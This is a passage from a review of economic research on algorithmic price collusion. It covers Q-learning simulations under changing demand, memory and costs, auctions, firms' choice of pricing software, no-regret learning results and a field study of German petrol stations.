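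Random entry reduced collusion more than any other change tested in the 2020 study. An outside firm entered and left the market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods. The profit gain fell below 60 per cent, and both algorithms played a best response in fewer than 10 per cent of sessions. Punishments were mild, and a sizable fraction of undercuts were profitable.

Calvano and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty and a larger table. But in the version that alternates between one firm and two, the table needs only 15 extra rows, for the periods when the outsider is absent, so uncertainty is probably the main problem there. Profits remained well above the competitive level even though punishment often failed to deter undercutting, so at least some of the high prices in this market must come from something other than effective punishment.

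### Booms and slumps

Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that if firms can see demand before they set prices, collusion is hardest to sustain in booms. Undercutting is unusually profitable then, while the punishment comes later, when demand may have returned to normal.

Ye tested this prediction with two Q-learners that sell an identical product with no production costs. At a market price of p, customers buy θ − p units in total, where θ is 6 in a slump and 10 in a boom. Slumps and booms are equally likely in every period, whatever happened before. The monopoly price is 3 in a slump, when it earns each firm 4.5, and 5 in a boom, when it earns each firm 12.5.

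By charging slightly less than its rival, a firm can take the rival's half of the profit as well. It gains about 4.5 in a slump and 12.5 in a boom. Under grim trigger, it then loses the average collusive profit of 8.5 in every later period. The monopoly price is therefore sustainable in booms if

8.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 12.5, which means δ ≥ 0.595.

If δ is between 0.5 and 0.595, firms can still charge 3 in slumps but must charge less than 5 in booms to weaken the temptation to undercut. Below 0.583, the highest sustainable price in booms is lower than the price in slumps. At δ = 0.5, the highest sustainable boom price is only 1. Below 0.5, firms cannot collude in booms or slumps.

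The algorithms could choose from 11 prices, and Ye ran 1,000 sessions at each δ. Prices and profits in the table are averages over the sessions with the most common pattern.

| | δ = 0.66 | δ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common pattern | Lower prices in booms (60% of sessions) | Higher prices in booms (79% of sessions) |
| Average price in slumps | 1.44 | 2.14 |
| Average price in booms | 0.77 | 3.13 |
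| Share of monopoly profit | 33% | 72% |
| Share of monopoly profit with constant demand | 27% | 85% |

Impatient algorithms charged less in booms than in slumps, and patient ones charged more, which Ye considers qualitatively consistent with Rotemberg and Saloner's model. But the switch occurred at much higher values of the discount factor δ than in theory. Lower boom prices were the majority pattern when δ was between about 0.57 and 0.70, and higher boom prices became the majority only above 0.90. In theory, firms can already sustain the monopoly price in both booms and slumps at δ = 0.66.

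The view that payoffs and noise select the outcome can explain this difference. At δ = 0.66, a firm that undercuts the monopoly price loses about 16.5 in discounted profit from the punishment that follows. That loss is larger than the gain from undercutting by 12 in a slump, but by only 4 in a boom. Collusion is possible in both cases, but algorithms that learn from noisy experience may need the larger margin found in a slump.

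Learning also changes profits in ways that incentives alone do not explain. Algorithms trained through booms and slumps earned more at low δ, and less at high δ, than those trained under constant demand. Ye suggests that at low δ, the value of future booms keeps the estimated value of high prices in slumps higher, so prices fall more slowly. At high δ, the firms more often fail to match each other's prices, which lowers their profits. These explanations are tentative. At δ = 0.66, the most common price pattern also varied with the learning rate and exploration schedule, neither of which appears in Rotemberg and Saloner's model.

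### Removing different parts of an algorithm's memory

In Ye's baseline, each algorithm's inputs are current demand, last period's demand and both of last period's prices. Removing these inputs one at a time shows which ones the pricing patterns depend on.

As the punishment view predicts, algorithms with δ = 0.66 and no memory of past prices settled on the same competitive price in booms and slumps in at least 99.7 per cent of sessions. At δ = 0.96, however, removing past prices from memory made almost no difference. Both algorithms still charged more in booms in 79 per cent of sessions, or 80 per cent when past demand was removed too.

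In these cases, theory allows only one-shot equilibrium prices, which are 0 and 0.5 on this grid. The algorithms could still price higher in booms without contradicting theory, by charging 0 in slumps and 0.5 in booms. Unless they did this in most sessions, they set supracompetitive prices where theory rules them out.

Too few random choices cannot explain this, since an algorithm that observes only current demand has 22 entries in its table and makes about 250,000 random choices, more than 11,000 per entry. Xu and Zhao's account fits better, because the repeated inflation of estimates they describe keeps prices high for longer as δ rises. But patient algorithms without memory do not always keep prices high, since those in the 2020 study ended close to the one-shot Nash price.

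Even with memory, punishment in Ye's patient pairs was unreliable. For most exploration schedules, the best available undercut was unprofitable only about half the time, compared with more than 95 per cent in the 2020 study. Undercutting was unprofitable more often in slumps than in booms, in line with Rotemberg and Saloner's reasoning. Ye regards the punishments as strong enough to sustain the high profits, but the support for that conclusion is weak because about half of the best undercuts were profitable.

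Removing only past demand from the algorithms' memory had an effect that theory does not predict. Demand in one period does not help predict demand in the next, and a firm can usually infer past demand from its own past price. Yet at δ = 0.96, the share of sessions with higher prices in booms fell from 79 to 45 per cent, while the share with one unchanging price rose from almost nothing to 28 per cent. Ye suggests that the algorithms could no longer distinguish a rival's response to demand from undercutting. They may have responded by charging the same price all the time.

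A similar problem arose when only one firm could see demand. At δ = 0.66, both firms charged 0.5 in every session. At δ = 0.96, the uninformed firm usually kept one price, while the informed firm varied its own and earned 10.7 per cent more. Collusion theory does not explain why a patient firm would accept this, but an algorithm that still earns a good average profit may never learn to respond.

### Price cycles and fluctuating costs

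When firms take turns setting prices, theory allows two forms of high pricing. Maskin and Tirole, whose model Klein used, showed that firms can settle on a constant price or follow an Edgeworth cycle, the pattern of gradual undercutting and sudden jumps that appeared in Klein's simulations with 25 prices. The average price over a cycle can be well above cost.

At the bottom of the cycle, each firm would prefer the other to raise its price first. In Maskin and Tirole's model, firms resolve this by choosing at random between waiting and jumping to a higher price. A greedy Q-learner cannot deliberately randomise, which may explain why the same firm always jumped in those simulations. Theory allows cycles, but it rules out this one because the firm that jumped was not playing a best response.

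Gonzalo Ballestero added random changes in production costs to Klein's market. Cost changes give a firm a reason to lower its price even when it is not trying to take customers from its rival, so theory suggests they should make collusion harder. The algorithms still earned supracompetitive profits. When cost uncertainty was modest, they could settle on constant prices or Edgeworth cycles, but when it was large, the only outcome was price wars.

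This agrees with the usual inference but does not show that the algorithms recognised and punished undercutting. Changing costs also make the profit from a given price less predictable, and algorithms that condition on costs need a larger table. Either effect could make coordination harder to learn.

### Unequal memory and the spread behind an average

In theory, a longer memory lets firms use more strategies but doesn't determine which ones they will use, so it need not raise prices. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, varied memory in Klein's market with seven prices. One firm always remembered one period, while the other remembered zero, one or two. Each case had 1,000 runs at δ = 0.95.

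| Where the run ended | One period each | One period and none | One period and two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both charge 1/2, the monopoly price | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Edgeworth-like cycle | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Average price over all runs | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

In Siegieda's runs, price cycles disappeared when one algorithm had no memory, but prices settled one step above cost in almost three-quarters of those runs. With simultaneous pricing, this would be one of the extra one-shot equilibria that a price grid creates. Prices became more stable mainly because they became more competitive. Siegieda concludes instead that unequal memory stabilises collusion, and ranks prices as higher when one algorithm has no memory than when both have equal memory, but the distribution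 of prices contradicts that ranking.

The remaining 26 per cent of these runs are harder to reconcile with theory. If both firms charge 1/3, each earns 0.111. The firm with memory could earn 0.139 by charging 1/6 instead, and its memoryless rival would not respond as long as the rival's strategy stayed the same. At a common price of 1/2, the firm would gain even more from undercutting. These high prices are therefore spurious collusion. The collapse in the other runs is what one would expect if collusion normally requires both firms to respond to undercutting.

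Giving one firm a second period of memory doubled the share of runs at the monopoly price. This could mean the firm learned better punishments, but its table also grew from 49 entries to 343, so under the same exploration schedule it made about 50 random choices per entry instead of about 370. The simulations also don't include two firms that both remember two periods, so the effect could come from longer memory itself rather than the difference between the firms. In the remaining cycles, the firm with more memory earned 0.132 per period and its rival only 0.059, so extra memory sometimes let it take advantage of its rival.

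Averages hide much of this variation. With equal memory, the average price was 0.42, but no run could settle there because that price was not on the grid. Most runs ended at a constant 1/3 or 1/2. In the cycles, the lower of the two prices averaged 0.30 and the higher 0.63. All the runs had the same market, learning rule and starting Q-values, and differed only in the random choices made during training. Theory allows several outcomes here, and which one a pair reaches depends on its history. The average may therefore change because pairs reach one outcome more often than before, even if prices within each outcome stay the same.

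### Financial trading

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied collusion in a simulated financial market, where several traders have private information about an asset's value. If they all trade aggressively on this information, the price quickly reflects it and their profits shrink. They earn more if they all trade cautiously. According to Ye's summary of the findings, Q-learners come to trade cautiously either through price triggers or through biases in learning.

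With a price trigger, the algorithms trade cautiously until the price moves further than expected, then trade aggressively as punishment. The price must therefore be a reasonably clear sign of what the other traders did. Dou and colleagues found price triggers only when uninformed traders caused little random movement in the price and the price did not closely track the asset's value. Too much random movement triggers punishments by accident. If the price closely tracks the asset's value, the algorithms can learn too little from it about whether another trader has been aggressive.

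In the other conditions, the algorithms still earned high profits, but the cause was biased learning. Suppose an algorithm places a large order and loses money by chance. It lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. If it makes money by chance, it places more large orders and soon corrects the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and random price movements affect large orders more, so all the algorithms tend to trade too cautiously.

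Theory correctly predicts where price triggers fail, but not that profits stay high there. The same learning rule produced collusion in the strict sense in some markets and spurious collusion in others. An explanation that is right for one market may therefore be wrong for another, even if their prices and profits look similar.

### First-price and second-price auctions

Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz compared two common auction formats. The highest bidder wins in both, but pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. In these auctions, collusion means keeping bids low.

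If anything, theory suggests that low payments are easier to sustain in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. Suppose two bidders both value an item at 1, and one bids 1 while the other bids 0. The winner pays nothing, and the loser cannot gain by outbidding the winner, because it would have to pay 1. This is an equilibrium even if the auction is held only once. In a first-price auction, a winner who pays very little must have bid very little, so the loser could profitably bid more.

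The Q-learners did the opposite, learning to keep bids low in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute this to how bids adjust after an algorithm experiments. In a first-price auction, an algorithm that wins by a wide margin can save money by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, which helps both algorithms return to low bids. In a second-price auction, the winner gains nothing by lowering its bid, because its bid does not affect what it pays.

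Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price auctions became more competitive when bidders learned the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, an algorithm can work out what other bids would have earned, as in synchronous updating. If punishment were keeping bids low, better information about rivals should have helped keep them low by making deviations easier to detect. Bids rose instead, which favours the explanations based on mistaken or correlated estimates.

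### The predictions compared

| Change | Theory's prediction | Finding | What the finding helps to distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| More firms | Collusion is harder, but still possible at δ = 0.95 | Profit gain falls from 85% to 64% and 56%; three firms reach about 75% with more exploration and slower learning | Incentives from learning problems: both may matter. The recovery counts against too little exploration as the cause of high prices |
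| Unequal costs | Collusion is harder because the efficient firm is more tempted to undercut | Profit gain falls to 71%, and the less efficient firm benefits more | Failed coordination from a less profitable division. Also counts against the need for nearly identical algorithms |
| Random demand with visible prices | Little change | Profit gain falls to 80% or 70% | Incentives from noisy learning: favours noisy learning |
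| Random entry | Collusion is harder | Profit gain falls below 60%, with few best responses and weak punishments | Effective punishment from other causes: favours other causes for part of the high prices |
| Visible booms and slumps | Boom prices must be lower than slump prices only for δ between 0.5 and 0.583 | Lower boom prices are common up to about δ = 0.70 | Collusion that is possible from collusion that is robust: favours a need for robustness |
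| No memory of past prices, with booms and slumps | Competitive prices | Competitive prices at δ = 0.66, but boom prices usually remain higher at δ = 0.96 | Punishment from other causes: fits punishment at low δ, but not at high δ |
| Fluctuating costs | Collusion is harder | Only price wars remain when costs vary widely | Little, because both incentives and learning change |
| One firm without memory | Competitive prices | 74% of runs end one step above cost, and 26% higher | Punishment from missed opportunities: both appear in the same market |
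| More random price movement in financial trading | Price triggers stop working | Price triggers disappear, but high profits remain | Punishment from biased learning: favours biased learning in noisy markets |
| Auction format | Low payments are easier to sustain in second-price auctions | Bids stay low only in first-price auctions | Punishment from the way estimates adjust: favours the latter |

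## Whether a firm would choose such an algorithm

In most simulations so far, researchers gave both firms the same kind of algorithm and let it run for as long as it needed. A real firm picks its own pricing software, bears the losses while the software learns, and doesn't control what its rival installs. If high prices appear only with algorithms that are slow or easy to beat, firms may have no reason to use them.

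### How long a firm would have to wait

In the 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learners that explored a moderate amount took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is 97 years if firms change prices every hour, and about 19 months if they change them every minute. To a firm that discounts by 5 per cent a year, a profit 97 years away is worth less than 1 per cent of the same profit today, while one 19 months away is worth about 92 per cent. The algorithm's appeal therefore depends heavily on how short a period can be. Each period has to be long enough for customers to respond to the new price, or the algorithm learns nothing from its profit.

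den Boer and colleagues make a stronger objection, based on the simulation's own discount factor. At δ = 0.95, all the profits after period 165 together make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total value. In those first 165 periods the algorithms choose their prices almost entirely at random. The firms do earn more than the one-shot Nash profit in that time, 0.280 a period compared with 0.223, but only because most of the 15 available prices lie above the Nash price. With a price grid centred on the Nash price, random pricing earns 0.172.

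One reply is that the program's δ need not be the firm's own. A patient firm could install an algorithm with a δ of 0.95 because it learns well at that setting. The 165-period limit would then no longer apply, but the 97 years still would. Raising the program's δ to match the firm's patience doesn't work well. In the two-price version of the market, the share of pairs that learned to punish undercutting fell to zero as δ approached 1, even when exploration faded ten times more slowly.

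A firm also cannot simply speed up the learning. In that version, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the exploration rate has fallen below 29 per cent, and both algorithms still have to discover it at about the same time. While both mostly price low, they reach the high price together only when both happen to experiment with it, which becomes less likely as exploration fades. This helps to explain why almost no pairs learned to punish when exploration faded fastest. The share that learned to punish was 16 per cent when exploration took 1,231 periods to fall below 29 per cent, 46 per cent when it took 12,309, and still only 54 per cent when it took ten times longer again.

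Calvano and colleagues suggested that firms could train their algorithms in advance. Den Boer and colleagues reply that the algorithm has to learn how customers respond to prices, and it can learn this only from real customers. By contrast, a program can practise a board game alone because it has the full rules. Training a pricing algorithm in advance would therefore need a reasonably accurate model of demand. A firm with such a model could also use it to calculate what other prices would have earned, and in several of the studies above, using that information lowered prices.

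### Faster algorithms

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Kevin Frick tested whether newer methods converge faster, using soft actor-critic algorithms. Both the actor and the critic are neural networks, and neither needs a price grid. When a price of 1.70 does well, the algorithms also update their estimates for 1.69 and 1.71, whereas a Q-learner would revise only one entry in its table. They also learn where to experiment more and where to experiment less. They maximise average profit, so they need no discount factor δ.

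| Algorithm | Periods | Hourly price changes | Price changes every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, moderate exploration | 850,000 | 97 years | 19 months |
| Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 5.7 years | 35 days |

Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods in the market from the 2020 study, then switched off learning and forced each firm in turn to make the most profitable one-period undercut. The undercut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of these tests. In those cases, the rival cut its own price, and both prices then rose again. When Frick repeated the unprofitable undercuts for five periods, 83 per cent of them remained unprofitable.

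In the other 64 per cent of tests the undercut was profitable, though the gain was typically a few hundredths of a per cent or less. Some of these algorithms punished the undercut too weakly. Many others set high prices whatever their rival did.

The gains from undercutting look negligible partly because Frick averages them over the 100 periods that begin with the undercut. The average profit gain was about 30 per cent, which corresponds to a common price of roughly 1.56. A firm that undercuts that price by charging about 1.51 earns 0.9 per cent more in that period. If the rival never reacts, the average gain over 100 periods is about 0.01 per cent. One would therefore expect a gain of that size with no punishment at all, so it isn't evidence that the punishments nearly worked. It does show that the firms had little to lose from the mistake, because their prices weren't very high.

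The figure of 36 per cent also needs some care, because there is little to gain by undercutting a competitive price, whether or not the rival retaliates. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the one-shot Nash price, 41 per cent of undercuts were already unprofitable. The share fell to 29 per cent by period 30,000 as prices rose, then increased to 36 per cent.

A 30 per cent profit gain is less than the firms would earn by choosing prices at random from the same range. Frick's result weakens the claim that learning to punish must take a century, but the faster algorithms also collude less. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, which reached profit gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if firms set prices hourly. It priced high whatever its rivals did, so any rival that experimented could exploit it.

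### A rival with different software

Den Boer and colleagues also object that Q-learning works only if the rival uses it too, a problem that faster learning would not solve. In the published version of their paper, they point out that the simulated firms start at the same moment, with the same settings and the same possible prices. They argue that such close coordination suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

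To see what happens without one, they let Q-learning compete with Exp3, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards prices that have earned more. Exp3 is a no-regret algorithm, which means that whatever its rival does, in the long run it earns about as much as it would have by always charging the single price that turned out best.

The table shows the profit gain of the firm in each row, discounted at δ = 0.9999. This discount factor corresponds to a firm that changes its prices daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7 per cent.

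| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses Exp3** | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| **Firm uses Q-learning** | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The choice of software is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning whichever of the two its rival uses, but two firms that both use Exp3 earn less than two that both use Q-learning. As before, the gains are all positive only because of the price grid.

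However, Exp3 mostly took advantage of a Q-learner that was still experimenting, rather than defeating a trained one. The profits come from the first 84,516 periods, and with the exploration schedule used, a Q-learner still chooses at random 71 per cent of the time at the end of them. This is good evidence that Q-learning is expensive to train in a live market, but not evidence of whether a firm would replace an algorithm that had already learned to price high.

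### Choosing how much to explore

Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, gives firms a narrower choice. Each installs a memoryless Q-learner and decides only how often it experiments. The exploration rate then stays constant, and the firms care about their average profit in the very long run. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this game, both firms earn more than the one-shot Nash profit. (The theorem covers equilibria in which firms don't randomise their choice, for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, first-price auctions and pricing with the logit formula.)

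The proof is easiest to follow in the two-price market, with algorithms that ignore the future. Suppose firm A plays greedily and never experiments, while firm B experiments in 10 per cent of periods. Eventually B prices low often enough to push A's estimate for the high price below 0.1. From then on A always prices low, as explained earlier. B learns to price low too, but its experiments still make it price high 5 per cent of the time. B earns 0.095 on average and A earns 0.145.

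If neither firm experiments, the outcome depends on their starting Q-values. With some starting values, both firms keep charging the high price and earn 0.6 each. With any starting values, each firm averages at least 0.1 in the long run. Conjeaud assumes that the starting values are drawn at random from a wide range, so each firm can expect to average more than 0.1.

A firm whose rival is greedy should therefore be greedy too, since experimenting would leave it with less than 0.1. This makes two greedy algorithms an equilibrium. No firm earns 0.1 or less in any equilibrium, because if its rival experiments, it can switch to greedy play and earn more than 0.1, as firm A does.

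Conjeaud compares the greedy algorithm to tit-for-tat, because it leaves room for cooperation but switches to the low price when a rival takes advantage of it too often. The high prices are still spurious collusion under the strict definition. But a firm that installed an algorithm capable of discovering that undercutting is profitable would drive its rival's algorithm to the low price and end up worse off. Firms in this game therefore have a reason to choose algorithms that can't make that discovery.

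The theorem doesn't determine how far above 0.1 the profits will be. Conjeaud simulated this with 15 prices, the logit demand formula and 40 possible exploration rates for each firm. Besides the pair of greedy algorithms, the simulations had one other equilibrium, in which both firms explored more than would have maximised their joint profit. A firm that explores more than its rival learns sooner that undercutting is profitable, and can exploit the rival until the rival catches up. Competition over exploration rates therefore lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level.

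Two assumptions limit what this implies for real firms. The firms in the model can choose an exploration rate but not a better learning rule, such as synchronous updating. They also care only about the very long run, so waiting costs them nothing. Each simulation lasted two million periods, which is 228 years if prices are set hourly.

### Choosing to learn slowly

If waiting does cost something, profits during learning matter more than the final prices. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) study a market where the algorithms always end at the competitive price, and ask how fast a firm would want its own algorithm to get there.

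The two firms again choose between a high and a low price. Each algorithm keeps a probability of pricing high and steadily adjusts it in whichever direction raises current profit. If x is firm 1's probability and y is firm 2's, then x falls at the rate

(γ₁/2) × [(P − S)(1 − y) + (T − R)y].

Firm 1 chooses the learning rate γ₁. The term in square brackets is what the firm would currently gain by pricing low instead of high. It is a mix of P − S, the gain when the rival prices low, and T − R, the gain when the rival prices high.

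In the two-price market used throughout, those gains are 0.1 and 0.4. When firm 1 lowers its price quickly, firm 2 has less to gain from a low price and adjusts more slowly, so firm 1 can undercut it for longer. Both firms therefore want to learn as fast as possible. If learning speed has an upper limit, both choose that limit, and if it doesn't, the game has no equilibrium.

The result can reverse when P − S is larger than T − R. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues give an example with T = 9, R = 8, P = −1 and S = −3, so a firm gains 2 by pricing low against a low price and 1 by pricing low against a high one. Here, a firm that lowers its price quickly makes its rival do the same, which ends the profitable period sooner. If both firms start with a 90 per cent probability of pricing high and have a discount rate of 1, each chooses a learning rate of about 0.48 in equilibrium.

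At that rate, the probability of a high price takes about 2.5 units of time to reach zero. The length of a unit depends on the firms' patience, because the equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the discount rate. For firms that discount at 5 per cent a year, this would take about 50 years. An authority that checked only where the algorithms eventually settle would find nothing wrong.

For slow learning to be an equilibrium, a firm must also lose enough when its rival switches to the low price. The paper's condition is that T − P must be large enough relative to P − S. The two-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market easily meets the first condition, since P − S is 0.105 and T − R is 0.030. By a rough calculation from the paper's formulas, it narrowly fails the second, because T − P is about 1.4 times P − S and needs to be about 1.8 times. The theorem therefore doesn't show that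 firms would choose slow learning in that market.

The model also assumes that each firm commits permanently to its learning rate. A firm might gain by secretly speeding up its algorithm after its rival has committed to a slow one.

### Choosing among trained strategies

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, let firms choose both a strategy to start from and a speed at which to keep adapting it. They first trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in the 15-price market. They then sorted the resulting strategies by how well each did with its training partner and how well it did against an opponent that played a best response to it. This gave three types:

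- Less colluding strategies earned little with their training partner.
- Colluding strategies earned a lot with their partner but were easy to exploit.
- Robust colluding strategies earned a lot in both cases.

A firm picked one of these types and a learning rate, or started from random Q-values. It then played 10,000 periods against a rival it had not trained with. That is a little over three months at one price change every 15 minutes, a rate the researchers take from Amazon's pricing tool. Luo and colleagues simulated every combination of choices many times and looked for equilibria in the average profits.

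When both firms had a unit cost of 1, it was an equilibrium for both to choose the colluding type with a high learning rate of 0.5, and the profit gain was about 70 per cent. In another equilibrium, the firms randomised between that choice and robust colluding strategies that learned more slowly, and the profit gain was about 50 per cent. Fast learning protects an exploitable strategy because it can change before it has lost much, while a robust strategy does better by changing little.

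These results weaken the claim that high prices require a cartel agreement about software. The firms chose their algorithms separately, and the algorithms had not trained together, yet the firms still earned well above the competitive profit within a few months. Pairs of algorithms that had trained together or started from identical random values earned even more, with a profit gain above 80 per cent, and hardly adapted. Luo and colleagues suggest that an authority might treat that pattern as a sign of earlier coordination.

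But the result was sensitive to costs. When both firms had a cost of 0.8 instead of 1, both chose the less colluding type in the equilibrium without randomising. When one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion no longer persisted. The low-cost firm chose a less colluding strategy and hardly adapted it, while its rival chose mainly robust strategies. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 76 per cent with a much larger cost gap, but their firms could not choose their algorithms. Allowing that choice brings the simulations closer to the usual inference that unequal costs hinder collusion, and for the usual reason, that the efficient firm prefers to compete.

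When firms could also choose lower starting Q-values, which amount to expecting less cooperation from the rival, the equilibrium moved to robust strategies with those lower values, and profits fell.

The training cost the firms nothing and took place in the same market they later entered, with the same costs and demand. The study therefore answers the objection about commitment better than the objection about time. The algorithm still needs either a long period of learning or an accurate model of the market.

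### High prices without threats

The studies above limit firms to particular algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that holds for any no-regret algorithm. One seller, the learner, installs such an algorithm, and the other, the optimiser, chooses the pricing policy that earns it the most against that algorithm. Prices end up within a constant factor of the monopoly price, even if the optimiser can only draw its prices from a fixed random distribution and so never reacts to the learner's prices.

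In the basic model, two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. A buyer takes one unit from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. If prices come in steps of 0.1, competition leads to a price of 0.1 or 0.2, and neither seller earns more than 0.1 a period.

Now let the optimiser toss a coin in every period and charge 1.0 or 0.4. The learner's average profit from each price worth considering is:

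| Learner's price | When it makes the sale | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Half the time when the optimiser charges 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | Whenever the optimiser charges 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | Whenever the optimiser charges 1.0, and half the time when it charges 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | Always | 0.30 |

The learner settles on 0.9, since a no-regret algorithm can't keep earning less than the best fixed price would. To win every sale, the learner would have to cut its price to 0.3, and it would earn less. The optimiser sells only when it charges 0.4, so it earns 0.2 a period, at least twice what it would earn under competition. The buyer pays 0.65 on average.

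The optimiser sells nothing when it charges 1.0, but those periods keep the learner's price high. If the optimiser charged 0.8 every time, it would win every sale at first, but the learner would then move to 0.7 and a price war would follow.

With a finer grid and a better distribution, both sellers can do well. Suppose the optimiser's price is above p with probability u/p, for every p between u and 1. The learner then earns about u from any price in that range, so it loses nothing by charging just under 1. A slight change to the distribution makes that price strictly the best. The optimiser wins the sale whenever it charges less, and earns u × ln(1/u) on average. This is highest when u is 1/e, and both sellers then earn about 0.37. The average price is 2/e, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove much smaller constants, but also give numerical evidence for at least 2/e.

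The learner shares in the profits in general, not just in these examples. If the optimiser earns a lot, it must often be selling at high prices, and the learner could have taken many of those sales by charging some fixed price. A no-regret algorithm earns at least about as much as it would have by charging that fixed price, so its profit is substantial too.

Neither seller would necessarily want to change its software. The paper proves this for learners that satisfy a stricter condition called no swap regret, which means the algorithm could not have earned more by substituting some other price every time it charged a given price. Against such a learner, drawing prices from some fixed distribution is a best response among all possible algorithms, up to an amount that becomes negligible over time. The seller using the learner has no reason to switch either, because the learner already does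 as well as any algorithm could against a rival that never reacts, so the two choices form an equilibrium.

But if both sellers use algorithms with no swap regret, prices become competitive. So two algorithms that lead to competitive prices together can each support high prices when paired with something else. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a proposal for regulators to require algorithms from the families that provably reach competitive prices. This would work only if the requirement applied to every seller.

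The theorem assumes that the total quantity sold doesn't depend on price, that the learner can see how its rival sets prices, and that the optimiser sticks to its policy while the learner adapts. The results also hold with smoother demand, but only if customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

### What this means for defining collusion

The equilibrium between a no-swap-regret learner and an optimiser that draws its prices from a fixed distribution seems to be neither collusion in the strict sense nor spurious collusion. The optimiser never responds to the learner, so it cannot threaten it. The learner responds only by moving to whatever price has been earning the most, which is what we would want a competitor to do. Neither seller is overlooking a better policy, as it would be in spurious collusion.

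The prospect of the learner's response deters the optimiser from undercutting, so that response could be called a punishment. But by that standard, every competitor that reacts to a lower price is making a threat. If a punishment must cost the punisher something, this equilibrium isn't collusion in the strict sense, although its prices are well above the competitive level and each seller's choice is a best response to the other's. Prices stay high because the optimiser commits to a policy and expects the learner to adapt to it.

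Arunachaleswaran and colleagues think the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), however, Jason Hartline, who helped develop the regulatory proposal, objects to calling this outcome collusion. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's coauthors, says in the same article that he doesn't know what regulators should do. Banning no-swap-regret algorithms would make little sense, since prices fall if everyone uses one.

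A test based on regret would at least identify the right seller in the coin-tossing example. With the learner charging 0.9, the optimiser could have earned 0.8 in any period by charging 0.8. Instead it earned nothing when it charged 1.0, and only 0.4 when it charged 0.4. An auditor checking for forgone profits would therefore find them in every period, even though the seller made no threats.

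## Whether the explanations carry over to language models and real markets

Auditing a seller for forgone profits requires data on its costs and demand. Economists who study real markets often have only prices, and may not know which sellers use pricing software. They also cannot retrain the software with a different δ or force it to undercut. Researchers can run such experiments on language models, but language models do not learn prices the way Q-learners do, so some of the explanations would have to work differently for them.

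### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), the first large field study, uses German petrol prices from 2016 to 2018. Petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. According to trade publications, pricing software that learns became widely available to stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it.

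The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced. They looked at how often it changed its price each day, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. Stations with a shift in the number of price changes went from six a day to nine on average, and those with a shift in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. The researchers identified 3,323 adopters, and more than half of the shifts came in the spring or summer of 2017.

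Clark and Ershov (2023), in their summary *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe a revised test for identifying stations that adopted algorithmic pricing. It replaced the size of price changes with a station's reactions to crude oil prices and local weather. About 20 per cent of stations then counted as adopters, down from about 30 per cent.

Stations that buy pricing software may also have better managers, who could raise margins even without it. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's other stations that had done so, because a brand's head office may subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to any one station's local market.

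The 2021 version gives these estimates of how adoption changed margins, which averaged about 8 cents per litre without it:

| Stations in the postcode | Who adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | +0.3, not statistically significant |
| Two | One station | −0.8, not statistically significant |
| Two | Both stations | +3.2, or 38% |
| Two | Both, in the first six months | +0.6, not statistically significant |
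| Two | Both, in the next six months | +1.2, significant only at the 10% level |
| Two | Both, after a year | +3.9 |

The revised study found a rise of almost 40 per cent in markets with two or three stations where every station had adopted. The published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), again reports no rise unless every station had adopted.

In the 2021 version, the estimated effect of both stations adopting comes from only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes. The researchers conclude that margins began to rise about a year after both had adopted, but the estimates also fit a gradual rise from the start. The estimate for the rise after a year is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 7.4 cents.

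### Which explanations fit the petrol data

Under repeated-game theory, stations could have sustained high margins before the software arrived. They could already see each other's prices, and with six price changes a day and a 5 per cent annual discount rate, the discount factor between price changes (δ) is above 0.9999. An explanation must therefore account for why margins rose only after both stations had adopted the software.

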